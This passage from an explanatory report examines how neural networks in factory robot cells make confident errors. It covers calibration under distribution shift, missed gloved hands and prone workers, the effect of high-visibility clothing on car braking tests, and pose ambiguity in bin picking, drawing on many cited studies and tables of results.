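With two classes, softmax reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−lead)). A bracket in the bin scores 0.95 and a cup on the bench scores 0.05, so the network makes no mistakes on pictures like those it trained on. A glove dropped in the bin scores 0.73 and the robot reaches for it, perhaps while the worker's hand is still in the bin. A bracket on the bench scores 0.27 and the robot ignores it. Real networks combine thousands of such patterns, and nobody wrote any of them down. In tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, detectors missed many more objects on new backgrounds, which suggests that this dependence on background is widespread.

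### Calibration, and why a shift can undo it

If confidence scores run too high, the obvious fix is to correct them. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all predictions with confidence p, a share p is right. Guo and colleagues measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions n_m out of n:

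ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

If a network gives 1,000 pictures a confidence of 0.9 and gets 800 right, and gives another 1,000 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 600 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, 0.05.

Their preferred correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the raw scores (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0), and the confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.74. Engineers choose T by trying values on pictures kept out of training. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a test with 100 classes, and a 152-layer network's ECE from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

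Temperature scaling is of limited use to a robot because it never changes which class scores highest. With two classes, it also preserves the order of different pictures' scores, and a tie between the classes gives 0.5 at any temperature T. A two-class person detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore make exactly the same decisions before and after the correction. More accurate confidence scores help an engineer choose a threshold, or help software that weighs the score against other evidence, but they add no new information about the picture.

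The correction also depends on the pictures used to choose T. Guo and colleagues assume that these come from the same distribution as the pictures the network will process later. A calibrated network might give 1,000 hands a confidence of 0.9 and get 900 right. If the plant then changes its gloves, the network might give 1,000 hands in the new gloves the same confidence but get only 600 right. T has not changed, so it does not correct for the new gloves.

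Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on a large scale. They distorted test pictures in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and compared temperature scaling with several other methods. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under weak distortions, but the ECE grew much larger as the distortions got stronger. On online advertising data, it did worse under shift than no correction at all. When the team gave letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most of the methods produced confident answers. The best all-round method was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. Five networks gave most of the benefit. However, confidence became less reliable as the shift grew for every method, including ensembles.

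These networks are old, and some newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older designs with three from the early 2020s that were pretrained on a much larger collection of images. The newer models were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older model had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. As the images became more distorted, the newer models made more errors but their ECE fell.

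Much of this good calibration comes from two errors cancelling out. A shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which brings the two closer together in a model whose confidence starts too low. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.76 and is right 86% of the time on familiar pictures, but has an average confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time on distorted ones. Its confidence matches its accuracy on the distorted pictures, but its error rate has more than doubled, from 14% to 30%. Underconfidence is still better than overconfidence near people, and correcting it can backfire. Temperature scaling on familiar pictures improved these models' calibration on such pictures, but it left one of them, EVA, worse calibrated on strongly distorted pictures than with no correction.

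Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained models for medical images by training them further on a smaller, specialised set. On distorted pictures of skin, calibration error again rose with classification error, including in the newer models. The researchers conclude that the earlier robustness came from training on vast amounts of similar data rather than from the networks' design.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging about fine-tuning. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or a different stain on a tissue sample. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. A further test showed that this was due to the pretraining, not the models'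 larger size. The two results are compatible, since fine-tuned models can start out better and still get worse as the shift grows.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found an easy way to improve the calibration of single models under shift, even on medical scans. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the pictures used for choosing T, about one for every ten. This often worsened calibration on familiar pictures, and with ensembles it tended to do harm.

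Neither team tested factory images. A plant that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand pictures of its own cell is much like the hospitals, with a narrow task, a small training set and a standard camera setup. It will probably benefit from pretraining, but it should measure calibration again on its own pictures after fine-tuning, because the figures published for the original model may no longer hold.

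### Detectors and the background class

Unlike a classifier, a detector can return nothing, and this changes how it fails.

A typical detector evaluates many candidate regions in each image. During training, a candidate that overlaps a labelled box closely enough counts as an example of that box's class. Most of the others count as background, and the network learns to give them low scores for every class. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes the standard setup as training models to find the listed classes while ignoring all other objects. Background therefore includes floors and walls, as well as every spanner, trolley and coat that the annotators had no reason to label. It also includes any half-hidden person they overlooked.

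A detector can mistake an unknown object for a known one. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a detector that has no class for zebras and labels one "horse". The unknown object shares enough features with a known class that the detector scores it as a member of that class, as in feature collapse.

A detector can also make the opposite error and treat a person as background. Suppose a worker is lying under a conveyor in a position absent from the training pictures, and the candidate region around the worker gets a raw score of 1 for "person" and 4 for "background". Softmax gives the background 0.95 and the person 0.05, so the box falls below the threshold. The confidence score for "background" is as high as the score for the bracket at the start. This is an inference from how detectors are trained, since the research on unknown objects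 covers new kinds of object, not people in unfamiliar poses. But the training gives no reason to expect the detector to label a doubtful region "person".

Many detectors don't use softmax across the classes. They compute each class's score separately, as 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the scores needn't add up to 1. The raw scores (−4, −7, −8), for which softmax gave a top score of 0.94, now give 0.018 at best, and the detector reports nothing. This is an improvement for a part picker, but in a person detector it may only replace one silent error with another, because an unfamiliar view of a person could score as low in every class as an empty floor.

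Calibration offers little help with missed workers, because it compares confidence with accuracy only across the boxes a detector returns, and a missed worker has no box. A detector could be right about exactly 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 and still miss a third of the people.

According to *FindMeIfYouCan*, the threshold is normally the value that gives the best overall accuracy on a test set drawn from the training distribution. This measure gives no extra weight to missed people and does not ensure that the threshold suits unfamiliar scenes. Researchers are building "open-set" detectors that can report an object as unknown, but *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) notes, in the context of traffic, that most detectors in use still work with a fixed list of classes and have no explicit way of handling anything else.

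### Do large pretrained models remove the problem?

Much of this evidence comes from small networks trained on small datasets, so it may well apply less to the large vision models of 2025 and 2026. Those models have trained on such a broad range of images that few things in a factory would be entirely new to them. A model trained on images of thousands of kinds of glove, for example, is less likely to fail on another kind. The web collection that Li and colleagues searched already contained the blur and noise that once counted as unfamiliar, and both 2025 calibration studies attribute better behaviour under distribution shift to pretraining.

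*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of what remains. The Google team wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them with pictures, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 leading models six times. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest measure is how often a model gets all four variants right on four tries each (16 out of 16).

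| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a family | Same, picture-reading families only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

These results are strong and improving quickly, as the two versions of Fable show. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so on a single try the top models are at least as good as one person working alone. But people did best on questions about reading pictures, where the models did worst. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, which is a familiar problem when detecting a hand in a bin of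 parts.

More computing time did little to reduce these errors. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on picture-reading tasks. Presumably, if the model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the same misreading.

Repetition didn't help the best model much either. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of questions on one try, and on 97.9% if a single correct answer in four tries was enough, so it repeated almost all of its remaining errors every time. Weaker models were less consistent, so comparing several of their answers would expose more of their mistakes. Asking twice therefore becomes less useful for catching errors as models improve.

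Asking a different model is better, but the models' errors aren't independent. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which classified 8,573 failures from 24 models, reports a similar result. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. About a fifth of all failures came from misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role.

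A wrong answer in words can express doubt, which would be equivalent to a low score. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses. Most of the errors were therefore silent, meaning that a program reading the answer would have found no warning in it. The team didn't label the correct answers for hedging, so the test doesn't show whether hedging is a useful sign of error or just a habit of some models.

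None of these figures is an error rate for a robot. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, which makes the test much harder than a random sample of easy questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that ordinary people can reliably solve, also reports consistent weaknesses in perception, but it too tests general models that answer in words. A robot's detector has to output bounding boxes many times a second, and it is usually a much smaller network fine-tuned on a short list of classes. Such a network may lack some of a large model's breadth.

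The evidence suggests that pretraining makes unfamiliar inputs rarer but doesn't remove the mechanism that gives them high scores. Even with a larger training set, softmax still compares classes only with each other, and a detector still has no way to distinguish a scene with nobody in it from one where nothing matches its classes. Fewer errors benefit the person at the bench, but the remaining ones are harder to find before they cause harm. If a model misses one gloved hand in 100, a trial with 500 pictures of gloved hands should turn up about five misses, enough to alert the engineer. At one miss in 10,000, the same trial will most likely turn up none.

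## Errors in detecting people and hands

Factory workers often wear gloves, but most public collections of hand images show only bare hands. Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Testing human-hand segmentation on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data*, tested how well networks trained on such collections find gloved hands beside an industrial robot. They also measured the networks' uncertainty, so this is one of the few experiments near a robot that can distinguish silent errors from those made with high uncertainty.

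### Hands beside a robot arm

The team filmed one or two people working close to a small FANUC industrial robot arm, with one camera beside the robot and another on an operator's helmet. In some videos the operators wore gloves, crossed or interlocked their fingers, or moved their hands fast enough to blur the picture. The researchers chose 20 frames from each camera for each of eight conditions, 320 in all. In every frame they marked the hand pixels, from fingertips to wrist.

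The same kind of model was trained on four public datasets. EgoHands has 4,800 frames of everyday activities filmed through camera glasses, and Ego2Hands has 2,000 frames of people moving their hands in front of a head-mounted camera. The two industrial datasets are HADR, with 117,000 computer-generated pictures of hands seen from above, and HAGS, with 1,728 real pictures of people working with a robot, some wearing gloves.

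Each model was an ensemble of four networks, two of a design called UNet and two of one called RefineNet. Every network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a hand, and the ensemble averages the four. The team scored the result by its overlap with the hand-drawn marking:

IoU = |P ∩ H| / |P ∪ H|

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the pixels the model labels "hand" with the pixels that really show a hand. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If a hand covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 600 pixels "hand", 400 of them correctly, the two sets together cover 1,200 pixels and the IoU is 400/1,200, or about 0.33. The mean IoU over many images is written mIoU.

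The measure of uncertainty is predictive entropy. For a pixel p and the two classes c, "hand" and "background", it is

E(p) = −Σ P(c|p) log₂ P(c|p)

where P(c|p) is the ensemble's average probability for class c. Entropy runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided). If all four networks give a pixel a 0.03 probability of being a hand, the entropy is 0.19. If two give 0.03 and two give 0.97, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 1, so disagreement between networks counts as uncertainty even when each is confident. Entropy doesn't show which class the ensemble favours, since 0.03 and 0.97 give the same value.

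The researchers then averaged the entropy over the N_h pixels that really show a hand:

Ē_h = (1/N_h) Σ E(p), summed over the pixels p in H

The table gives the results for a cluttered bench. Its last column shows how often an alarm based on entropy flagged the images.

| Model trained on | Hands shown | Overlap (mIoU) | Uncertainty on hand pixels | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoHands | Bare, one operator | 0.361 | 0.223 | 0% |
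| | Gloved, one operator | 0.184 | 0.211 | 20% |
| | Blurred by motion | 0.103 | 0.126 | 4% |
| Ego2Hands | Bare, one operator | 0.318 | 0.275 | 2% |
| | Gloved, one operator | 0.171 | 0.198 | 11% |
| | Blurred by motion | 0.115 | 0.165 | 3% |
| HADR | Bare, one operator | 0.419 | 0.261 | 0% |
| | Gloved, one operator | 0.279 | 0.329 | 45% |
| | Blurred by motion | 0.239 | 0.287 | 17% |
| HAGS | Bare, one operator | 0.479 | 0.283 | 0% |
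| | Gloved, one operator | 0.465 | 0.272 | 0% |
| | Blurred by motion | 0.278 | 0.292 | 50% |

Uncertainty should rise when the hands are unfamiliar. With the EgoHands model, gloves cut the overlap by about half, but uncertainty fell slightly, from 0.223 to 0.211. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, so the safer reading is that uncertainty didn't respond. The result is clearer for blur, which reduced overlap to 0.103 and uncertainty to 0.126. An ensemble that was about 98% sure of every hand pixel would have the same entropy. With two operators, gloves cut the overlap from 0.306 to 0.115 and uncertainty from 0.278 to 0.215.

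In their January 2025 preprint, Jalayer and colleagues concluded that the models trained on everyday images were probably labelling hand pixels as background with high confidence. The journal version, published in June, omits that sentence and says only that these models don't consistently become more uncertain on unfamiliar hands. The EgoHands figures are the same in both versions. (The journal adds standard deviations and corrects one Ego2Hands overlap from 0.308 to 0.318.)

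The original conclusion is probably right, although averages can't prove it. Overlap also falls when a model labels other things "hand", and these models did mistake a hammer's wooden handle for one. But if the EgoHands model had confidently found every blurred hand, its overlap would fall to 0.1 only if it also wrongly labelled an area about nine times the size of the hands. The example pictures suggest it didn't label that much. When two gloved operators made unusual gestures, the model marked a few pixels of their forearms, the hammer handle and parts of the robot, and the alarm didn't flag the image.

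The models trained on industrial images did better. Their uncertainty rose in every unfamiliar condition, though only slightly for blur. Gloves were familiar to the HAGS model, and its overlap barely changed when the operator put them on. Its uncertainty fell by 0.011. The EgoHands model's uncertainty fell by almost the same amount, 0.012, even though its overlap halved. An engineer looking only at uncertainty could not have told which model could handle gloves.

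Training data may not explain the whole advantage, because the camera viewpoint also differed. The team tested the HADR and HAGS models on side-camera images and the other two on helmet-camera images.

The alarm is new in the journal version. It averages entropy over the pixels that the model itself labels "hand", because no hand-drawn marking is available while the robot is working. It flags an image when this average exceeds Q₃ + 1.5 × IQR, calculated from images held out from the training collection. Q₃ is the value that three quarters of those images fall below, and IQR is the width of the middle half of the values. The alarm flagged at most 8% of images in familiar conditions. With the HAGS model, it flagged 98% of images of two bare-handed operators making unusual gestures. But a hand that the model confidently labels background contributes nothing to the average, so the alarm works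 only if the model labels some pixels "hand", correctly or not.

These results show that confident errors on hands occur, but not how often they would occur in a working cell. Each condition had only 20 images, all from the same nine videos. Both network designs date from the 2010s, and the team deliberately skipped the fine-tuning on pictures of the test cell that a factory would normally do. Even the "familiar" pictures showed a room and a robot that were new to the models. Every model scored above 0.80 on held-out images from its own collection, but none reached 0.50 here.

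Overlap is also a stricter measure than a stopping function needs. A robot could stop for a hand even if the model found only a third of it. The number of images in which the model missed a hand entirely would be more useful, but the paper doesn't report it.

### High-visibility clothing and the road tests

Public measurements of how workwear affects the detection of whole people beside factory robots are hard to find. *DICL-Qwen3VL* (2026), one of the few recent papers on clothing in industrial images, is about recognising the workwear itself. It reports that workwear varies more in colour, texture and style than helmets and safety vests do, both between companies and between job roles. A detector that works in one plant may therefore face unfamiliar clothing in another.

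Tests of road vehicles provide better measurements. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested the automatic brakes of three 2023 cars at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes 167 runs in which a car approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h. All three cars had cameras, and two also had radar. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in those places make a walker easier for people to recognise because they show the movement of a human body.

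The table shows how much the cars slowed before reaching the dummy with low beams on and 20 lux of street lighting, the level recommended for American crossings. The figures come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
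| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow for the figure wearing the strips at any light level. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the figure into segments, so it no longer looked like a complete person. They note that real safety clothing has its strips on bright fluorescent cloth, which might preserve the outline.

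In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA tested this with real workwear on four newer cars. A dummy crossed in front of each car in ordinary clothes, then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers of the highest American visibility class. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
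|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four cars | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

High-visibility workwear barely changed the total number of runs without a collision, but it greatly affected the Honda's results. At night, the Honda hit the dummy in workwear at about 40 km/h in all five runs, without warning or braking. The Malibu did better when the dummy wore workwear. Darkness had a larger overall effect, reducing the number of runs without a collision from 18 to 12 when the dummy wore ordinary clothes.

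These collision rates don't apply to a robot cell. A car must react within a second or two on a dark road, and it can fail to brake because of its tracking or braking logic even if its detector has found the dummy. Reflective strips also send light back towards its source, so they look brightest to a camera near the lamp, such as one in a car with its headlights on. Ceiling lights wouldn't have the same effect, though a lamp mounted beside the robot's camera might. AAA's daytime runs are closer to a well-lit factory, and the workwear didn't make the results worse in those runs.

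The finding that clothing can help one detector and cause another to fail does carry over, and people can't predict the effect from how visible the clothes look to them. The supplier of a robot cell can't assume that brighter overalls make workers easier to detect, or that a good result with one camera system will hold for another. The only reliable check is to test the installed system with the clothes its workers wear.

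Such a test also has to take place where the machine will work. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle whose program judged from camera images whether someone was in its path. The program seemed to work on test datasets but did less well in the field. A different network that outlined each person in the image worked well. The researchers also tried using a laser sensor to find people by the reflective strips on their vests, but this fails when something covers the strips.

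### Crouching and lying down

Workers near a robot crouch to pick up a screw or lie down to reach under a conveyor. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) tests how such postures affect detection by changing the poses of computer-generated people while keeping the people and their surroundings fixed. The test used OWLv2, a general detector that accepts class names as text, with the prompts "person" and "worker". The share of the 968 people it detected fell by 14.7 percentage points when the poses changed.

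Some of that loss came from size, since a crouching person is shorter in the picture. When the researchers matched people's heights in the pictures, the loss was still 10.0 points. Even that result doesn't isolate posture completely, because posture can also change a person's outline and hide parts of the body. The paper also reports that people in these postures are less likely to remain in the data after annotation. Filters meant to improve a training set can therefore remove the pictures that a person detector most needs.

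Search-and-rescue research shows how badly detectors can fail on people in positions missing from their training data. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) compares detectors trained on a full dataset with the same detectors trained without any examples of people lying down. The detectors used laser measurements, in some cases combined with camera images. Removing those examples lowered average precision (a score that penalises both missed and false detections) only modestly for most methods on the whole test set, but average precision on people lying down collapsed almost entirely, regardless of the detector's design.

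This is strong evidence about the cause, because the training examples changed while the detectors and the test stayed the same. The overall score fell only modestly, so a supplier could show buyers a good average for a detector that misses nearly everyone on the floor.

For *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers* (2026), Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues interviewed seven Canadian suppliers of systems that warn drivers of construction machines about people nearby. The suppliers said that cameras with learned detectors may miss a person lying on the ground and may be unreliable when someone is crouching or only their upper body is visible. The cameras can also mistake traffic cones and fire hydrants for people. Low light, fog, heavy snow and dirty lenses make detection worse.

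These are sellers' accounts, so they contain no error rates, but sellers have little reason to invent faults in their own products. Some sellers believe that training on industrial or construction images works better than training on road traffic images, which fits what Jalayer and colleagues found for hands. A buyer would struggle to check this. Gauthier and colleagues found that information on detection limits and training was often missing or inconsistent.

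### Hidden bodies and wrong joints

A workbench hides the legs of anyone standing behind it, which may make detectors more likely to miss that person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often pedestrian detectors miss people in road images when particular joints are hidden. The average gap in miss rate was 21.1% for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2% for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7% for eyes, ears and noses. The detectors also missed people more often when they stood with their legs aligned, as people working at a bench often do.

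The comparison doesn't prove that hidden legs cause all of that gap. A pedestrian behind a parked car may have hidden ankles, but may also be small or far away. A robot cell has a fixed layout, so its engineers can collect pictures of people behind that bench. Without such pictures, they can't expect a detector trained mainly on pedestrians to work equally well there.

Occlusion can also make software report a wrong position instead of none. In *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a person pointed at objects on a table to tell a robot which one to use. When the left arm crossed in front of the resting right hand, the software put the right wrist in the wrong place. It then reported "ghost gestures" from a hand that wasn't pointing. The same kind of error would give a plausible but wrong position to a robot that tracks a worker's joints to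 keep its distance. Moving the camera might prevent this, but the researchers note that other objects in the workspace make it hard to find a good place for it.

Another option is a sensor that doesn't need a clear view. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a laboratory assembly cell in which the worker also wears a motion sensor on the hand. The system gives more weight to whichever source appears more reliable at the time. To judge the camera's skeleton, it checks whether bone lengths and joint angles are physically possible. This could expose a badly misplaced wrist, but not a wrist in a wrong position that is still anatomically possible. Jalayer and colleagues add that wearing such devices all the time can frustrate workers.

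### Views from above

A ceiling camera avoids many obstructions but shows people from an angle that is rare in ordinary photographs. A fisheye lens lets one camera cover a whole room, but it also distorts the picture. Wakai, Sato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* that people appear rotated in these pictures, and very small near the edge. Ordinary detectors are designed for upright people in undistorted images. They also tend to favour larger figures, so they miss smaller ones.

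The team, from Panasonic and Chubu University, unrolled each round picture into a panorama and divided it into tiles that get smaller towards the edge, roughly as the people do. On a large test set, this improved the average precision for locating distant people by 32.0 points over the best earlier method. A gain this large suggests that the earlier method performed badly on those people, even though its designers had trained it on overhead fisheye images.

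Distance is less of a problem inside a robot cell. In the collection that Wakai and colleagues analysed, three quarters of the people were at least 80° away from straight down, which is more than about 11 metres away for a camera 3 metres above the floor. Someone 2 metres from the point below the camera would be at about 45° and look large in the picture. The angle of view matters more in a cell, because a person almost directly below the camera appears mostly as a head and shoulders.

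The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on data from the viewpoint where it will be used. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) describes a laser sensor mounted on a crane in an industrial hall. Public data from that viewpoint were lacking, so the researchers recorded and labelled their own and retrained several detectors on them. A factory that mounts a learned detector above a robot may have to do the same, and repeat the work if it moves the camera.

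### The missing factory numbers

Bajrami and colleagues could have taken the measurements missing here in the two production cells they studied. Their camera system used a public body-pose network without retraining it. When the depth camera returned no valid distance for a joint, for example at an edge or on a shiny surface, their software used a value from a neighbouring pixel. If that pixel showed the wall behind the worker, the software would put the joint in the wrong place without warning.

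The paper gives no figure for how often the network missed an operator or misplaced a joint. Non-disclosure agreements with the two companies prevented the team from publishing its data in full. Such agreements may help explain why most public figures come from laboratories and roads. Laboratories can publish their failures more easily than factories can, but their volunteers know they are in a test and don't spend eight hours a day beside the robot.

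## Errors in recognising and grasping parts

A picking robot can count some of its failed picks because its gripper's fingers close further when there is no part between them. Researchers have therefore measured failed picks, sometimes with real industrial parts, much more thoroughly than failures to detect workers.

### From the bin to the gripper

Most industrial systems start from a computer model of the part. The software finds a part in the image and estimates its pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. An engineer has already marked where the gripper can hold the part on the computer model, and the software uses the pose to work out where those places are in the bin. It then ranks the possible grasps, discards those that would cause a collision, and sends the best remaining one to the arm.

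| Step | How a confident error can enter |
|---|---|
| Detect the part | A similar object nearby gets a high score |
| Estimate its pose | A wrong pose fits the image as well as the right one |
| Score the grasps | A grasp that will slip gets the top score |
| Move the arm | The part has shifted since the camera took the picture |

*Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems fail at the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and elsewhere. An undetected part stays in the bin, and if no marked grasp is reachable, the robot stops until someone helps. These two failures only delay the work, but an inaccurate pose sends the arm to the wrong place.

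### Finding the wrong object

A detector can recognise the right kind of object but pick out the wrong one. Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, simulated a grocery item behind a wall of 3 to 12 other items. The target was visible in every scene with 3 items in the wall, but in only 12% of scenes with 12. Yet the average confidence of Grounding DINO, which searches for objects by name, was 0.40 in both cases. When the 12 items hid the target, the detector still reported it 91% of the time, and each time it had marked a similar item nearby.

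Another detector, OWLv2, did better. Its average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04 as the target disappeared, although a gap that small makes it hard to choose a reliable threshold. Moving the camera solved the problem, since in every scene at least one of 24 other viewpoints showed the target. But a robot that moved its camera only when Grounding DINO's confidence was low would rarely have done so.

Mistaking one part for another matters when left-hand and right-hand brackets share a bin, or when a new version of a part arrives before the old stock has run out. The error is harmless in a bin of identical brackets, because any bracket will do.

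Foreign objects are a problem for systems that don't identify parts. When detection fails, the Mercedes-Benz system can fall back on a network that proposes grasps for any surface left in the bin. This assumes that everything in the bin is the right part, so the team recommends skipping the fallback where foreign objects or packaging are likely.

### Shiny and transparent parts

Many picking systems use a depth camera to measure distances. Polished metal can reflect light away from the camera or reflect light from elsewhere into it, and clear plastic lets light through to the surface behind. The depth image may then have a hole or, worse, a plausible distance to the wrong surface.

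In *Pickalo*, Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a system that picks shiny metal parts with an inexpensive camera. With the camera's own depth images, grasp success fell from 96.9% in a five-minute test to 88.5% over 30 minutes. When a neural network calculated depth from the camera's two views instead, success over 30 minutes was 96.3%. However, a network that fills every hole in a depth image can fill one incorrectly, and the image then no longer shows that data were missing there.

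Depth is hard to judge without a depth camera. In *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*, Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call pose estimators "notoriously overconfident". They ran three estimators on ordinary colour photographs and used the resulting poses in simulated grasps. At least 80% of the position error lay along the camera's line of sight. Grasp success ranged from 3.8% for a toy ape to 100% for several boxes, depending on the object, estimator and gripper.

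The team then trained a small network to use the disagreement between the three estimators to predict whether a grasp would succeed. With data from all the objects, its predictions were right about 89% of the time for a two-fingered gripper and 91% for a more flexible hand. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the version of each network that scored best on the test data. Training and testing also used the same objects, so the results don't show how well the method works on a new part.

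### Parts that look the same either way round

Some poses are ambiguous even in a perfect image. In *Object Pose Distribution Estimation for Determining Revolution and Reflection Uncertainty*, Hagelskjær, Arapis and colleagues (2025) worked with a nearly cylindrical part of a Novo Nordisk injection device. A small square recess on one side shows which end is which and how far the part has turned about its axis. If the recess faces away from the camera, the part looks the same either way round.

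Most pose estimators return only their best pose, so when two opposite poses are equally likely, the estimator will be wrong half the time. Comparing the pose with the depth image doesn't help, because a reversed part has almost the same visible surface. The factory's earlier software rejected poses that differed from the measured surface by more than 2.5 mm, but a reversed pose could pass this check.

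The new method starts from one estimated pose and generates 720 candidates: 360 rotations about the axis, each with the part facing either way. A network scores every candidate against the measured 3D points, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The robot accepts a pose only if at least 99% of the probability lies within a 15° range. If the two facing directions each have a probability of 0.5, the method can't tell the part's ends apart, and the robot doesn't accept a pose.

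On 200 real examples of the recessed part, the method accepted 31%, or about 62, and got all of them right. With so few accepted examples, the true error rate could still be almost 5%.

The researchers then ran the old and new systems in a real cell until each had made ten correct insertions. The old system made 18 grasps, 8 of which led to incorrect insertions. The new system made 20 grasps and no incorrect insertions. It used ten grasps to insert parts, five to flip parts whose pose was uncertain, and five to turn parts that were facing an unsuitable way.

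Two extra grasps avoided eight wrong placements. That is worthwhile if a wrong insertion can damage the part or the machine, as the researchers say it can. The new system also worked without the second camera and test fixture that the old one needed. But each extra grasp takes time and creates another chance to drop a part beside a worker.

Ten insertions are too few to establish that the method is reliable. Hagelskjær (2026), in *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties*, ran the same method until it had made 40 successful insertions, and its success rate was 89%. A system with that success rate would complete ten insertions without an error about 31% of the time. The longer test also exposed a different error. The poses were right when the camera took the picture, but some parts then moved as the gripper pushed past their neighbours, and no confidence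 score calculated from that picture can reflect the movement.

The follow-up tested adding a camera to check the part in the gripper, a tray where the robot can put the part down and grasp it again away from the others, and a second view of the bin to help resolve ambiguous poses.

| System | Successful insertions | Grasps per insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 89% | 2.5 |
| With check in the gripper | 100% | 2.8 |
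| With tray | 100% | 2.25 |
| With tray and second view | 100% | 2.05 |
| With all three | 100% | 1.91 |

The full system was more accurate and more efficient, so avoiding errors doesn't always require more grasps. It also made no errors in ten attempts on each of two types of metal part from a robotics competition, though one type needed an average of 3.3 grasps per part.

To combine the two views, the software multiplies their probabilities for each pose and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the first view gives the two ends 0.5 each and the second gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the combined result is 0.98 and 0.02. The calculation assumes that the views are independent once the pose is fixed. But the same network interprets both, so it could make the same mistake twice. If it gave the wrong end a probability of 0.9 in each view, the combined probability for that end would be about 0.99.

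The method also considers only poses of the expected part, so softmax could give high confidence to a pose of a similar but wrong part.

### Grasp scores on new objects

Some systems skip pose estimation and use a network to score possible grasps directly. This approach should suit factories whose parts change often, but results on unfamiliar objects vary widely.

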